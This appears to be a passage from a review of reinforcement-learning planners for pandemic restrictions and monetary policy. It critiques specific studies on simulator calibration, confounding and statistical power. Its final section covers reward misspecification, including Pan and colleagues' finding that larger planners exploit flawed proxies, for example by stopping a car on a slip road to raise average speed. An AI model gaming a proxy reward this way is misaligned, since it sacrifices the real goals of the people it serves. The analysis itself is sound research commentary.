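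An epidemic in a single district lasts at most 25 weeks, so there are about 245,000 possible schedules with up to six weeks of closure. Libin and colleagues searched every possible schedule in a version of the model without randomness. They did this for ten districts with different age mixes, for $R_0$ of 1.8 and 2.4, and for all three limits on closure. They then trained planners in the random version and ran each learned rule 1,000 times. The learned rules matched the best schedule in every case.

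Libin and colleagues also trained one planner to control 11 closely linked districts in Cornwall and Devon. These districts have about 2 × 10⁵⁹ possible joint schedules, so nobody can check how close the planner came to the best one. It prevented more infections than 11 planners trained separately, especially when $R_0$ was 1.8. They suggest that a faster epidemic leaves less time to act and so less opportunity to coordinate.

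The single-district test is good evidence that RL can solve this type of problem inside a simulator. However, the planner observed the exact number of susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered people in each age group, which is information no health authority has.

Libin and colleagues also have better evidence than most about whether their simulated school closures resemble real ones. In 2009 the school summer holiday began 11 weeks after swine flu emerged in Britain, and the epidemic had two peaks. Their model reproduces both. Nobody had set the holiday dates in response to the flu, so this comparison avoids the usual confounding. An emergency closure might still work less well than a holiday, because parents would have to keep working and children might mix elsewhere.

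### Acting on late and incomplete data

Kompella and colleagues gave their planner a more realistic view of the outbreak. Their town has 1,000 people, 300 homes and a hospital with room for ten patients. The planner observes the current restrictions and a summary of test results. Each day, tests cover 2% of people without symptoms, 30% of those with symptoms and everyone who is critically ill, and miss 1% of infections among those tested.

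A person's chance of catching the virus on a given day is

$$P = 1-\prod_{k}(1-a_k)$$

where the product covers the day's contacts with infectious people and $a_k$, which averages 0.03, is how easily person $k$ spreads the virus. Five such contacts give a risk of 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%.

The planner can move up or down one step a day on a five-stage scale. Stage 0 has no restrictions, stage 2 closes schools and hair salons, and stage 4 also closes offices and shops. Apart from a small charge for changing stage, the reward is

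$$r=-0.4\,\max\!\left(\frac{n-10}{10},\,0\right)-0.1\left(\frac{\text{stage}}{4}\right)^{1.5}$$

where $n$ is the number of critically ill people. A day at stage 4 costs as much as having 2.5 more critical patients than the hospital can take. Deaths do not appear in the formula, and a later section covers what happened when researchers gave planners in this simulator badly chosen rewards.

Training used two neural networks. One chose the stage from test results alone, and the other evaluated those choices with access to the true number of infections. A health authority would need only the first network, so the planner could benefit from the true number in training without depending on it afterwards.

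Kompella and colleagues compared the learned rule with simplified versions of Sweden's and Italy's policies and with three simple strategies. Each simple strategy went to stage 4 after ten infections, stayed there for 30 days and then reopened at a fixed speed. The best of them reopened one stage every ten days. Over 30 simulated outbreaks, the learned rule beat it on every measure, partly because it stayed at stage 2 until a second wave was under control and only then reopened schools. The rule also worked in a town of 10,000 people without retraining, and it did only slightly worse when it could change stage just once a week.

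However, once the simple strategies had started, they followed a timetable regardless of how the outbreak developed. The learned rule's advantage may come largely from reacting to new information, which a rule based on hospital numbers could also do without machine learning.

The simulator is also only loosely calibrated to real data. The researchers adjusted the average $a_k$ until deaths peaked after about 30 days, as they had in Sweden. They tried values between 0.01 and 0.03 and chose the highest, 0.03, so a value above that range might have fitted better. The contact rates in homes, shops and offices are their "best guess". They call the work a proof of concept and say anyone advising a real community would first have to match the simulator to that community's history.

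Test results in this town arrive on the same day. *Optimal algorithms for controlling infectious diseases in real time* (Beregi and Parag, 2025) studies what happens when they arrive late. At each review, the paper's controller projects the epidemic forward under full lockdown, limited distancing and no restrictions, and picks the option with the lowest expected cost. It has no learned decision rule, so its mistakes reveal problems with the data that would also affect a trained planner.

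The simulated disease resembled COVID-19, with an $R_0$ of 3.5 and an average of 6.5 days between one infection and the next. Restrictions were reviewed weekly by a controller with a target of 5,000 new infections a day. With perfect data, the controller kept infections near this target. With an average reporting delay of seven days, it acted too late, which caused a higher first peak and larger swings afterwards.

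Without restrictions, infections with this disease multiply roughly 3.9-fold in seven days, so when the week-old reports show 1,000 new infections a day, the true number is already about 3,900. Under a lockdown, infections fall and the reports overstate them, so the authority keeps restrictions for longer than it needs to.

When only 30% of infections were reported, the controller reached its target for reported cases while true infections stayed well above it. At that rate, an average of 5,000 reported cases a day means about 16,700 true infections. An authority that knew the reporting rate could adjust its target to correct for this, but not for chance variation in the reports, which sometimes made the epidemic look controlled when it was not.

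Reviewing restrictions every 14 days instead of every seven had much the same effect as a reporting delay. The simulated population spent a similar share of time under restrictions whether the data were perfect, late or incomplete, so Beregi and Parag attribute the worse results with late or incomplete data to badly timed restrictions. Their controller still did better than a fixed threshold or a fixed cycle of lockdowns, except when reports were extremely late. They also found that Ebola may be easier to control than COVID-19, because a controller's success depends on how fast the disease grows as well as on the quality of the data.

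A planner that uses data from recent weeks can make up for some of the delay, since a rising trend suggests that the current number is higher than the latest reported one. Bolshov and Chumachenko note that in the King County study, a planner with a 20-day record did better than one with five or 40 days. A longer record cannot help with a change in the epidemic that has not yet appeared in the reports.

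### Simulators fitted to America and England

*Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa et al., 2021) fitted the AI Economist framework to COVID-19 in the United States. The 50 states and Washington, D.C., each choose among ten levels of restriction, and the federal government pays everyone a daily subsidy of $0 to $55. All 52 governments learn by RL, and their rewards weigh deaths against economic output. Stricter measures reduce transmission but raise unemployment. Subsidies reduce a state's economic loss, which gives it a reason to accept stricter measures.

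The researchers simulated the period from March 2020 to April 2021 under both the real decisions and the learned rules. The learned rules were stricter at first but relaxed sooner. They led to considerably fewer deaths but higher average unemployment. Federal welfare was 4.7% higher than under the real decisions, and 33 of the 51 states and districts did better.

Part of the federal gain came from cutting subsidies from $630 billion to $35 billion. The simulator treats everyone in a state alike, so it does not represent unemployed families who rely on the payments. The recommended amount also depends heavily on the objective. When the researchers quadrupled the federal government's weight on health relative to the economy, the planner spent $4.4 trillion.

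Trott and colleagues used a simple formula for the decision rule so that people could inspect it. Its weights show that states tighten restrictions as infections rise and relax them as more people recover or get vaccinated, which makes sense. They also show a strong shift towards looser restrictions as time passes, whatever the state of the epidemic. The rule has apparently learned part of the timetable of one outbreak, in which vaccines always arrive in January 2021. This would have been harder to spot in a large neural network. The researchers suggest that a practitioner might train the rule to rely less on the date.

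Trott and colleagues fitted the simulator to data from 2020 and tested it on the first four months of 2021, a stricter test than most of the thirteen reviewed studies used. It accounted for 54% of the variation in unemployment in the test period but only 35% of the variation in deaths. When they varied how strongly restrictions affected jobs and transmission, the learned rules kept their advantage except when both effects changed a lot. This checks for mistakes about the size of an effect, but not for the possibility, which they acknowledge, that the link between restrictions and transmission is partly spurious.

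The rule might also act at the wrong time if a state used it with up-to-date test results. In the simulator, a measure changes transmission only after 29 days, because that delay gave the strongest correlation in the data. But the researchers inferred infections from deaths, so the 29 days probably include much of the time between catching the virus and dying of it. Up-to-date test results would therefore give the rule much fresher information than it had in training.

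The learned rules also benefited from hindsight, since they started in March 2020 in a simulator fitted to the whole year. Iannucci and colleagues removed most of this advantage in their study of England. Their planner starts in August 2020 with transmission rates estimated from the previous five months, and updates them as new bed counts arrive. Some hindsight remains, because they used data up to December to tune how quickly people become infectious and recover.

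The study tested two kinds of rule for setting restrictions. One raises restrictions a level at each of three thresholds for the number of occupied intensive-care beds. The other is the Q-learning table, which the planner retrains before every decision, using 80,000 simulated runs for each of 25 plausible sets of transmission rates. Either rule could change restrictions up to 30 times in 300 days, compared with the government's 20 changes.

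When the weight on restrictions was low (0.2), Q-learning and the threshold rule earned almost the same total reward, and both earned more than the government's measures. At weights of 0.5 and 0.8, both avoided strict measures and let hospital wards get fuller, and Q-learning earned more than the thresholds. A health authority that strongly prefers to protect hospitals could therefore use the thresholds, which the public can understand, and lose very little reward. With a social and economic burden similar to that of the government's measures, the planner's gains came from restricting slightly earlier and relaxing strict measures somewhat earlier.

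Iannucci and colleagues point out that the planner was trained on the same formula used to judge it, while officials had relied on advice from many experts. The formula is uncertain because the paper gives two versions of the penalty for overwhelmed hospitals, 100,000 points above 6,000 beds and a million points above 5,000.

One planner learned from the unfolding epidemic without first practising in a simulator. It updated its 800-cell table once every ten days, or 30 times in all. The planner reacted late, and intensive care ended up considerably fuller than under the government's measures. A single epidemic is far too short for this type of learning, so the planner needs a simulator.

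The simulator for England closely matches the real bed counts, including the peaks, but the researchers had estimated its transmission rates from those same counts. One of its published settings also looks badly wrong. An unvaccinated infectious person has a 9.5% daily chance of entering intensive care and a 9.2% daily chance of recovering, so about half of these people end up in intensive care. In reality, only a tiny minority did. If the researchers used these values, the model could match the bed counts only by having far fewer infections than England had, and therefore much less immunity. They compared only bed counts, which would not reveal the mistake.

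### Caution, fatigue and new variants

In most of these simulators, people hardly change their behaviour unless the planner orders them to. In the town of 1,000, residents follow the rules in 99% of hours, regardless of how long the restrictions last or how many people are ill. In the American simulator, a given level of restriction always leads to the same transmission rate in a given state.

The simulator does not model voluntary caution, which makes restrictions look more necessary than they are. With no measures, everyone in the simulated town catches the virus and infections peak around day 25. Real people would start avoiding one another before then. Kompella and colleagues calibrated the simulator to Sweden because its light restrictions seemed to show the virus's natural course, but Swedes could still choose to stay at home. The simulator's spread rate therefore includes their caution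 as a fixed amount, which cannot rise when an outbreak gets worse or fall when it ends.

A simulator that ignores lockdown fatigue can overestimate how well repeated lockdowns work. Suppose that each infected person would infect 2.5 others and that a first lockdown cuts this by 70%, to 0.75. If a second lockdown is a fifth less effective, it cuts the number by only 56%, to 1.1, and the outbreak keeps growing. Bolshov and Chumachenko describe a planner that learned to start with a strict lockdown and then repeat short ones whenever infections returned. That strategy depends on the later lockdowns working as well as the first. Trott and colleagues warn that their simulator ignores such fatigue.

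Two surveys from 2026 describe attempts to add human behaviour to epidemic models. Most studies treat compliance as a fixed number or a penalty in the reward, but Bolshov and Chumachenko found two exceptions. In a model of Changchun and Shanghai, people cooperate more when they have food and other necessities, and the results favoured a small but steady supply. The planner's policy led to fewer simulated infections than the official measures. In a model of four other Chinese cities, the planner tracks how much movement people have lost and gradually gives older losses less weight. In the Guangzhou simulation, it preserved about 63% of normal movement and put 25.9% less strain on hospitals than an earlier RL method.

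As with simulated taxpayers, these results are only as reliable as the researchers' description of behaviour. A wrong description could be worse than none if officials trusted the model more because it included behaviour.

*Empowering Epidemic Response* (Liu, Liu and Liu, 2026) describes another approach, in which people follow distancing rules inconsistently and the planner chooses the maximum level of compliance. The planner weighs the years of healthy life saved against their cost, with a year valued at $10,000, $50,000 or $100,000. This is more realistic than assuming that everybody obeys, but a government can only choose its orders and how to enforce them, so it still needs a separate estimate of how many people would comply.

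A more infectious variant can make existing restrictions too weak. If each infected person infects 0.8 others under some set of measures, a variant that spreads 50% more easily raises this to 1.2. New variants can also distort the simulator. The England study covers August 2020 to June 2021, when the faster-spreading Alpha variant took over, but its model has only one transmission rate for each restriction level. Alpha's extra spread would therefore inflate the estimated rates for the restrictions in force at the time, making them look less effective than they were.

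Re-estimating transmission from new data helps with the first problem. Beregi and Parag found that their controller could adapt to a new variant or to weaker compliance. Once vaccines were available, the King County planner handled both Alpha and Delta, with no lockdown for Alpha and 18 days of lockdown for Delta.

Planners could also prepare for changes that nobody has measured yet. A research team could train one rule in several simulators with different assumptions about caution, fatigue and the next variant, and keep it only if it performs acceptably in all of them. Bolshov and Chumachenko recommend testing rules across such a range of models. Several of the thirteen teams varied $R_0$ or other settings, but none trained a planner to do well in the worst case instead of on average.

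## Interest rates in models fitted to historical data

Central banks have decades of quarterly records on inflation, output and interest rates, so researchers who train interest-rate planners usually fit the simulator to those records. The records cover far more time than those of any epidemic. But each country has only one economic history, and its officials set interest rates in response to what they expected to happen next.

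### The Taylor rule and the loss function

The usual benchmark for these planners is a formula that the economist John Taylor published in 1993, which described the Federal Reserve's decisions quite well:

$$i = r^{*} + \pi^{*} + 1.5\,(\pi-\pi^{*}) + 0.5\,x$$

Here $i$ is the interest rate, $\pi$ is inflation and $\pi^{*}$ is the inflation target. The *output gap* $x$ is the percentage by which output is above or below its normal level. The *natural rate* $r^{*}$ is the interest rate, after subtracting inflation, that neither speeds up the economy nor slows it down. If $r^{*}$ and $\pi^{*}$ are both 2%, the rule sets a rate of 4% when inflation is on target and output is normal. If inflation rises to 4% and output falls to 1% below normal, the rate becomes 4 + 3 − 0.5 = 6.5%. The coefficient on inflation is greater than one so that when inflation rises, borrowing becomes more expensive even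 after subtracting inflation. Flak (2025) notes in *Teaching an Artificial Central Bank to Conduct Monetary Policy* that Federal Reserve officials commonly consult rules of this kind when they make decisions.

Researchers compare rules with a *loss function*, and the planner's reward is the loss with a minus sign in front:

$$L = w_\pi(\pi-\pi^{*})^2 + w_x x^2 + w_i(\Delta i)^2$$

The weights $w$ express how much the central bank cares about each goal, and $\Delta i$ is the change in the interest rate since the last decision. Some studies leave out the $\Delta i$ term. The formula squares each miss, so it penalizes inflation two points off target four times as much as inflation one point off.

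### A rule learned from twenty years of American data

In *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning*, a discussion paper from Germany's Bundesbank, Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021) fitted a simulator to American data from mid-1987 to mid-2007. They estimated how inflation and output depend on their own recent values and on recent interest rates, once with linear regression and once with two small neural networks. The networks reduced the average squared error by 25%, but they have 52 parameters in total, compared with 12 in the regressions, and the data cover only 80 quarters.

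Hinterlang and Tänzer then trained planners in each of these two economies. Each training run started from the conditions in a randomly chosen quarter of the historical data and lasted up to 50 quarters. The planner observed inflation and the output gap, in some versions also for the previous quarter, and set an interest rate of zero or more. Some planners learned a linear formula like Taylor's, and others learned a nonlinear rule encoded as a neural network.

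To test the rules, the researchers replayed the twenty years with each rule in place of the Federal Reserve's decisions. They kept the shocks, meaning the part of each quarter's inflation and output that the equations could not explain. The loss gives equal weight to inflation and output:

| Rule | Loss in regression economy | Loss in neural-network economy | Variability in 11 other models (Taylor rule = 1) |
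|---|---|---|---|
| Actual decisions | 1.91 | 1.91 | – |
| Taylor rule | 1.96 | 7.36 | 1.00 |
| Existing rule, stronger response to inflation | 1.93 | 4.41 | 0.85 |
| Existing rule, stronger response to output | 2.21 | 1.29 | 0.96 |
| Learned in regression economy, current quarter only | 1.80 | – | 0.88 |
| Learned in regression economy, with previous quarter | 1.87 | – | 0.79 |
| Learned in network economy, linear, current quarter only | – | 1.18 | 1.11 |
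| Learned in network economy, linear, with previous quarter | – | 1.24 | 0.81 |
| Learned in network economy, nonlinear, current quarter only | – | 1.04 | – |
| Learned in network economy, nonlinear, with previous quarter | – | 1.08 | – |

Hinterlang and Tänzer's main result comes from the neural-network economy, where the linear rules reduce the loss by over 35% and the nonlinear ones by over 43%, compared with what actually happened. In the regression economy, the best learned rule reduces the loss by only 6%.

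Most of the improvement also doesn't require machine learning. The Federal Reserve's reports include a version of the Taylor rule with a coefficient of 1 on the output gap, which reduces the loss by 32% in the neural-network economy. The advantage of the nonlinear rules depends on the weights too. Hinterlang and Tänzer point out that a central bank that cared equally about inflation and unemployment would give output a weight of about 0.125 instead of 0.5, because output typically moves about twice as much as unemployment. That weight shrinks the best nonlinear rule's advantage over the best linear rule from about 12% to about 2%, although the planners might have learned different rules if they had trained with it.

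The two economies also lead to very different advice, even though they were fitted to the same data and the planners had the same goals. If inflation is 4% and output is normal, the Taylor rule sets a rate of 7%. The simplest rule learned in the regression economy sets 11.3%, and its counterpart from the neural-network economy sets 6.3%. Hinterlang and Tänzer report each learned rule's loss only in the economy where it was learned. The rule from the regression economy would probably do badly in the neural-network economy, because it responds to the output gap even more weakly than the Taylor rule does. They attribute the Taylor rule's poor result in that economy to too weak a response.

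All of these results depend on the fitted equations still holding under the new rule. Hinterlang and Tänzer acknowledge that the Lucas critique applies, but they expect its effects to be small because the Federal Reserve was already implicitly targeting inflation throughout the period. This is reasonable for a rule that stays close to past decisions, but less convincing for one that sets a rate of 11.3% when the Taylor rule would set 7%. When inflation is above target, the nonlinear rule with the lowest loss even sets a lower rate if the economy is overheating than if output is normal. Hinterlang and Tänzer suggest that this combination may never have come up in the planner's training. If a central bank actually cut rates during an inflationary boom, households and firms would surely notice, and the fitted equations might no longer describe their behavior.

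### Why high interest rates can seem to cause inflation

The Taylor rule's loss of 7.36 is a reason for caution about the neural-network economy. When output is below normal in that economy, a higher interest rate raises inflation. In the replay, inflation is around 3% in 1990 and output is 2% below normal, so the Taylor rule sets a rate of 4.5%. That rate raises inflation further, which reduces output, and the economy moves away from both targets.

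Economists often find that inflation rises after interest rates do, a pattern called the *price puzzle*. A common explanation is confounding, because central banks raise rates when they expect inflation.

Suppose that each extra percentage point on the interest rate lowers inflation by half a point. With a rate of 4%, inflation would be 2% in half of all years and 6% in the rest, and the central bank can tell in advance which it will be. In years when inflation would be 2%, the bank keeps the rate at 4%. In the other years, it raises the rate to 8%, which lowers inflation to 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 4%.

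An analyst who has no record of the forecasts sees inflation of 2% in years with a rate of 4%, and inflation of 4% in years with a rate of 8%. The regression line is therefore inflation = 0.5 × rate, so the estimated effect has the right size but the wrong sign. If the central bank had raised the rate to 12% instead of 8% in the bad years, inflation would have been 2% every year, and interest rates would have seemed to have no effect.

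A planner trained on the regression line keeps the rate at 4% every year, because the line then predicts inflation of exactly 2%. In the actual economy, inflation would be 6% in half of all years, and the average squared miss would be 8, compared with 2 under the central bank. Testing the rule in the same fitted model does not reveal this error, because the loss there is zero.

Hinterlang and Tänzer, who do not use the term "price puzzle", suggest that the pattern in their neural network reflects the 1990s, when output recovered while inflation fell, partly because computers became cheaper. That may be right, but the regression economy has a similar oddity. After a one-point increase in the interest rate, output is 0.27% *higher* in the next quarter, and a slightly larger effect in the opposite direction a quarter later almost cancels this out. The direct effect on inflation is too small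 to distinguish from zero. If interest rates hardly matter in a model, no rule can do much better than another, which may be why the best learned rule gained only 6%.

Other equations fitted to American data imply that interest rates have a much larger effect on output. With inflation held constant, the coefficients in the regression economy imply that a permanent one-point increase in interest rates eventually lowers output by about 0.2%. Flak's equation, fitted to data from 1969 to 2024, implies a reduction of about 1.25%. A planner would therefore learn that interest rates are a weak tool in the regression economy but a strong one in an economy based on Flak's equation.

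An analyst can reduce the problem by adding the central bank's forecasts or early signs of inflation, such as commodity prices, to the data, but Hinterlang and Tänzer's equations contain only inflation, output and the interest rate.

### A check in eleven other models

Hinterlang and Tänzer also tested their linear rules in 11 macroeconomic models built by other researchers. In most of these, households and firms look ahead and adjust to the new rule, so the test partly addresses the Lucas critique. The last column of the table above gives the average variability of inflation and output relative to the Taylor rule.

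The learned rules that use the previous quarter's data reduced variability by about 20%. But the linear rule with the lowest loss in the neural-network replay made the other economies 11% more variable than the Taylor rule did. The existing rule with a stronger response to inflation, which did badly in the neural-network economy, reduced variability by 15%. A central bank that chose a rule from the replay alone would have picked one of the worst rules for the other models.

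This check excluded the nonlinear rules, which produced the 43% figure, because the researchers solved the 11 models in linear form. For the same reason, it ignored the zero lower limit on interest rates. There is therefore no evidence about how the nonlinear rules perform outside the economy they were trained in.

### How many years would it take to tell two rules apart?

In *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, Wang, Feinstein and Chen (2025) fitted a linear model to American data from 1955 to 2025. Each quarter, their planner can raise or lower the interest rate by half a point or leave it unchanged. Their main comparison covers six of the nine learning methods they describe, along with two versions of the Taylor rule and a central bank that never changes its rate. A simple Q-learning table did best, with an average total reward of −615 over simulated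 runs of up to twenty years, compared with −683 for the Taylor rule. Wang and colleagues conclude that simple methods can outperform sophisticated ones.

The results vary so much between runs that this conclusion is premature. The standard deviation was 310 for Q-learning and 502 for the Taylor rule, or about 417 when combined. The number of runs needed for each rule is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2\times 7.84\times 417^2}{67.5^2}\approx 600$$

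where $\sigma$ is the combined standard deviation and $\delta$ is the difference between the two averages. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Wang and colleagues used between 100 and 200 runs per method, which gives a chance of only about 20% to 40%. They also picked out the best of several methods after seeing the results, and the winner of such a contest has usually been lucky.

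In a simulator, researchers can easily fix this by doing more runs, or by exposing both rules to the same random shocks so that a lucky run helps both equally. If the two rules' scores then had a correlation of 0.9, about 120 runs would be enough.

A real trial comparing two sensible interest-rate rules would be impractical. Six hundred runs of twenty years is 12,000 years for each rule, so even with 200 countries randomly assigned, half to each rule, the trial would take 120 years. That figure is optimistic because a worldwide recession or oil shock hits many countries at once, so they do not count as independent runs. However, Wang and colleagues start their runs from conditions drawn from seventy years of history, which probably adds to the spread of results. A trial that began in normal times might need fewer countries, but it would still take far too long. Evidence about which rule is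 better therefore has to come mostly from models.

The difference is also small in economic terms. Inflation was typically 2.9 points from its target under Q-learning and 3.1 points under the Taylor rule, and unemployment was very slightly further from its target under Q-learning.

In Wang and colleagues' simulation, a central bank that never changes its rate scored −715, only about 5% worse than the Taylor rule. A more likely explanation than the one they give is that interest rates have little effect in the fitted model, which we should expect if the central bank spent the seventy years covered by the data offsetting the inflation it saw coming. Wang and colleagues suggest that their simulated economy rewards stability, but their penalty for changing the rate is at most 0.025 per quarter, while the total loss is between 11 and 14.

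Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they trained and tested every method in the same fitted model, so the results mainly show how well each one optimises within it. Flak notes that when an economy is linear and the loss is quadratic, standard control theory gives the optimal rule directly. Wang and colleagues' problem is of this type apart from the half-point steps, but they didn't compare their planners with the exact solution, which would have been a better benchmark for optimisation.

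### When a learned rule has something to gain

Flak's study shows more clearly when RL might be worth using. Its simulator is again fitted to American data, but the public's expectations are nonlinear. People mostly trust the central bank's target when inflation is at or below 2%, but base their forecasts largely on recent inflation when it is higher, which makes inflation more persistent. The loss function also penalises abrupt changes in the interest rate.

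The planner's loss was 11% lower than the original Taylor rule's, and about 6% lower than that of the best version Flak found by searching over the rule's coefficients. The planner did this without observing the natural rate, which the Taylor rule was given. When Flak made expectations linear, the planner only matched the original Taylor rule, and a tuned version of the rule would have easily beaten it. With much stronger nonlinearity, the planner's loss was 49% lower.

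The case for RL depends on how nonlinear the economy is, and the data provide little evidence about that. Flak's nonlinear description of expectations fits the historical surveys only about 1% better than a straight line. A central bank could reasonably believe either version, but the planner's advantage is 11% in the nonlinear version and zero in the linear one.

Flak also gave the planner the data that officials had at the time, from 1965 to 2020. Its recommendations had a correlation of 0.87 with the Federal Reserve's actual decisions, compared with 0.77 for the Taylor rule. This shows only that the recommendations were not outlandish, not that they were good. The match also depends on the estimate of the output gap, which can't be observed directly. Flak chose the estimate whose average and spread were closest to the simulator's. With estimates that differed markedly from the simulator's,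 the planner matched the Federal Reserve less well than the Taylor rule did, which Flak takes as a sign that the planner had adapted too closely to its simulator.

Flak sets the Lucas critique aside for now. People in the simulator look back at past inflation and do not anticipate how a new rule will work.

### Households that learn

Two other studies make households the learners, which could in principle help to predict how people would respond to a new rule.

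*Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model* (Chen, Cont and colleagues, 2025), a Bank of England staff paper, simulates a household that decides how much to spend, save and work while the central bank and the government follow fixed rules. The household starts with no knowledge of the economy and learns only from its own satisfaction. After about 750,000 simulated quarters, or nearly 190,000 years, its choices matched those of a fully informed, rational household. Chen and colleagues point out that learning would be much faster if many households learned from one another's experience.

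When training continued, the household drifted away from the rational solution and moved around it in long cycles. Chen and colleagues prevented this by freezing each decision once it came within 0.01% of the rational one. But this requires knowing the rational decision in advance, and someone trying to predict the response to an untried rule does not know it. Learning was also sensitive to technical settings. It succeeded only after the researchers made the learning steps 10,000 times smaller than the software's default, and it was much slower from some random starting points than from others.

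These results make it hard to use such households as stand-ins for the public. If a planner trained against them, their responses would depend on when the researchers stopped the households' learning and on the size of the learning steps. No survey or experiment with people determines either choice. An older theory, in which people forecast by averaging past data, predicts that people can settle into only two of the four combinations of monetary and fiscal policy that Chen and colleagues studied. The household in that study learned all four, so the choice of learning method can change which outcomes seem possible.

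In *Can an AI Agent Hit a Moving Target?*, a paper from the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office, Shi (2025) tested how a learning household reacts when policy changes without warning. After keeping the money supply constant for 27 years, the simulated central bank began increasing it by 1% a day. At that rate, the supply grows almost 38-fold in a year, which makes holding cash very costly.

After 60 years under the new policy, the learning households had cut their money holdings by only 22% to 25%, depending on how much they experimented, while a rational household would have cut them by about 90%. In real hyperinflations, people try to get rid of cash as fast as they can. Inflation settled at about 1% a day with the household that experimented more and about 1.5% with the one that experimented less. The second figure is puzzling, because prices cannot keep rising faster than the money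 supply unless households hold less and less money in real terms.

Shi says she chose such an extreme change because the learning household struggles to detect smaller ones. The household has little reason to change its behaviour when two policies lead to similar rewards. Even this change lowers a rational household's consumption by only about 0.3%. A planner trained against such households might predict that no one will react to considerable policy changes, the mistake Lucas warned about.

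Shi argues that simulated households that explore avoid the problem raised by the Lucas critique, because they change their behaviour when policy changes, whereas the equations in the interest-rate studies stay fixed. But a central bank needs to know how much behaviour will change, and Shi acknowledges that the model has yet to be matched to real data or human behaviour.

### What central banks do with these methods

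The Bundesbank and the Bank of England published these studies as the work of individual researchers, with notices that the views are not the banks' own. Hinterlang and Tänzer recommend adding RL to central bankers' toolkit, and Flak imagines officials using a trained planner's rule as one of several inputs when they set rates. The BIS lists more modest uses of AI, none of which involves choosing the rate.

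Central banks could also use planners to find faults in their models. In Flak's early experiments, the planner learned to keep inflation above target to guard against a spiral of falling prices. Flak judged this unrealistic because real-world inflation expectations had stayed fairly stable when interest rates were near zero, and changed the simulator. Flak has since begun training a planner in FRB/US, the large model that Federal Reserve staff use for policy analysis. In a first, rough test, the planner's loss was 5% lower than the Taylor rule's, but the planner changed interest rates too sharply. If a planner in such a model finds a strange rule that appears to work well, economists can check whether this is due to a real feature of the economy or an error in the equations staff already rely on.

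## Proxy indicators: what happens when the planner maximises the wrong number

The interest-rate planners minimise the sum of squared deviations of inflation and output from target. This sum is a proxy for people's welfare. Central banks track inflation because they can measure it and believe that keeping it steady makes people better off. Every planner relies on a proxy like this, and a bad one can lead the planner to do harm even when its simulator is accurate and people behave as the modeller expected.

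### Three kinds of mistake

A health authority that wants to limit both illness and the harm caused by restrictions could get the planner's reward wrong in three ways. It might give the right measures the wrong weights, such as by counting a closed school as a tenth as bad as the public thinks it is. It might omit something that matters, such as loneliness, which the planner would then ignore. Or it might include a measure that tracked the goal only because of how people and officials used to behave. Reported cases track infections while laboratories test at a steady rate, but a planner that controls testing can reduce reported cases by closing the laboratories. A health programme takes a similar risk if it rewards a planner for getting mothers to listen to recorded calls, on the assumption that listening improves health.

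The economist Charles Goodhart described how such measures fail in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975). British officials had relied on a past relationship between interest rates and the amount of money people held, and it broke down. Goodhart concluded that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the popular version as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure".

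The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. Under ordinary teaching, for example, test scores are a good guide to what pupils know. Once schools teach to the test, the scores become a less reliable measure and the teaching gets worse.

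Goodhart and Campbell wrote about people responding to a target, but a planner can make a measure unreliable even if the public does not respond, because it searches a huge number of rules for ones that raise its score. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, which is about language models, treats a flawed reward as a mixture of the true goal and an irrelevant feature. If the mixture is 80% goal and 20% feature, raising the feature by five points earns more than raising the goal by one. The planner will therefore neglect the goal if the feature is much easier to raise.

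### Stronger planners and sudden failures

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested nine flawed rewards in four simulations: road traffic, an Atari game, insulin dosing for diabetes, and Kompella and colleagues' pandemic simulator. They paired each flawed reward with a "true" reward, which they used only to judge the results. They trained planners of increasing ability, mainly by making the neural networks between 100 and 10,000 times larger.

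For five of the nine rewards, more capable planners did worse on the true reward, and in four of those cases the decline was abrupt. In one traffic simulation, the planner was meant to shorten the average commute but was rewarded for high average speed. Small networks learned to let cars merge smoothly onto a main road. Networks above a certain size learned to stop a car on the slip road so that nobody could merge. This raised the average speed by keeping the main road clear, but the drivers behind the stopped car were stuck. Average speed had tracked commuting time only because human drivers do not block slip roads in this way. An agency that tested a small planner and later upgraded it could get a completely different rule without warning.

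In the pandemic simulator, the true reward covered health, the economy and the political cost of restrictions. When Pan and colleagues gave health too little weight in the proxy, larger planners did no worse on the true reward. When they left out the political cost, larger planners did worse, again with an abrupt drop. The larger planner imposed strict rules before many people were ill. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but the researchers note that strict rules without visible illness might cause unrest.

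Many epidemiologists would call that a success. The planner failed only on the political term, which the researchers chose. The same problem is clearer in the insulin simulation. Pan and colleagues trained planners to reduce a patient's health risk, but took low cost as the true goal because the patient was assumed to be unable to afford the safest treatment. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, the larger planners' treatment cost more than it saved. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later reversed the roles in the same simulator, with cost as the flawed reward and health as the true one. That planner saved money but badly damaged the patient's health. In both experiments, the planner sacrificed the goal its reward left out, though neither experiment can establish how much a patient should pay for safety.

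Wrong weights caused harm less often than wrong measures in these tests. Larger networks caused harm with one of the four misweighted rewards, and with four of the five that used different measures or measured only part of the road. Nine examples are too few to generalise from, and the misweighted reward in the Atari game also caused harm when training ran for long enough. Weights can matter a great deal elsewhere, as they did for the subsidies in Trott and colleagues' model of American states.

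Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad planners automatically by measuring how far each planner's decisions differed from those of a trusted one. They tested three detectors on 13 pandemic planners, six of which they had labelled as bad. The detectors gave a bad planner a higher warning score than an acceptable one 45%, 60% and 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The detector that reached 88% reached only 57% in one of the traffic tests, so a regulator would have little basis for choosing a detector in advance.

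### Staying close to a trusted rule

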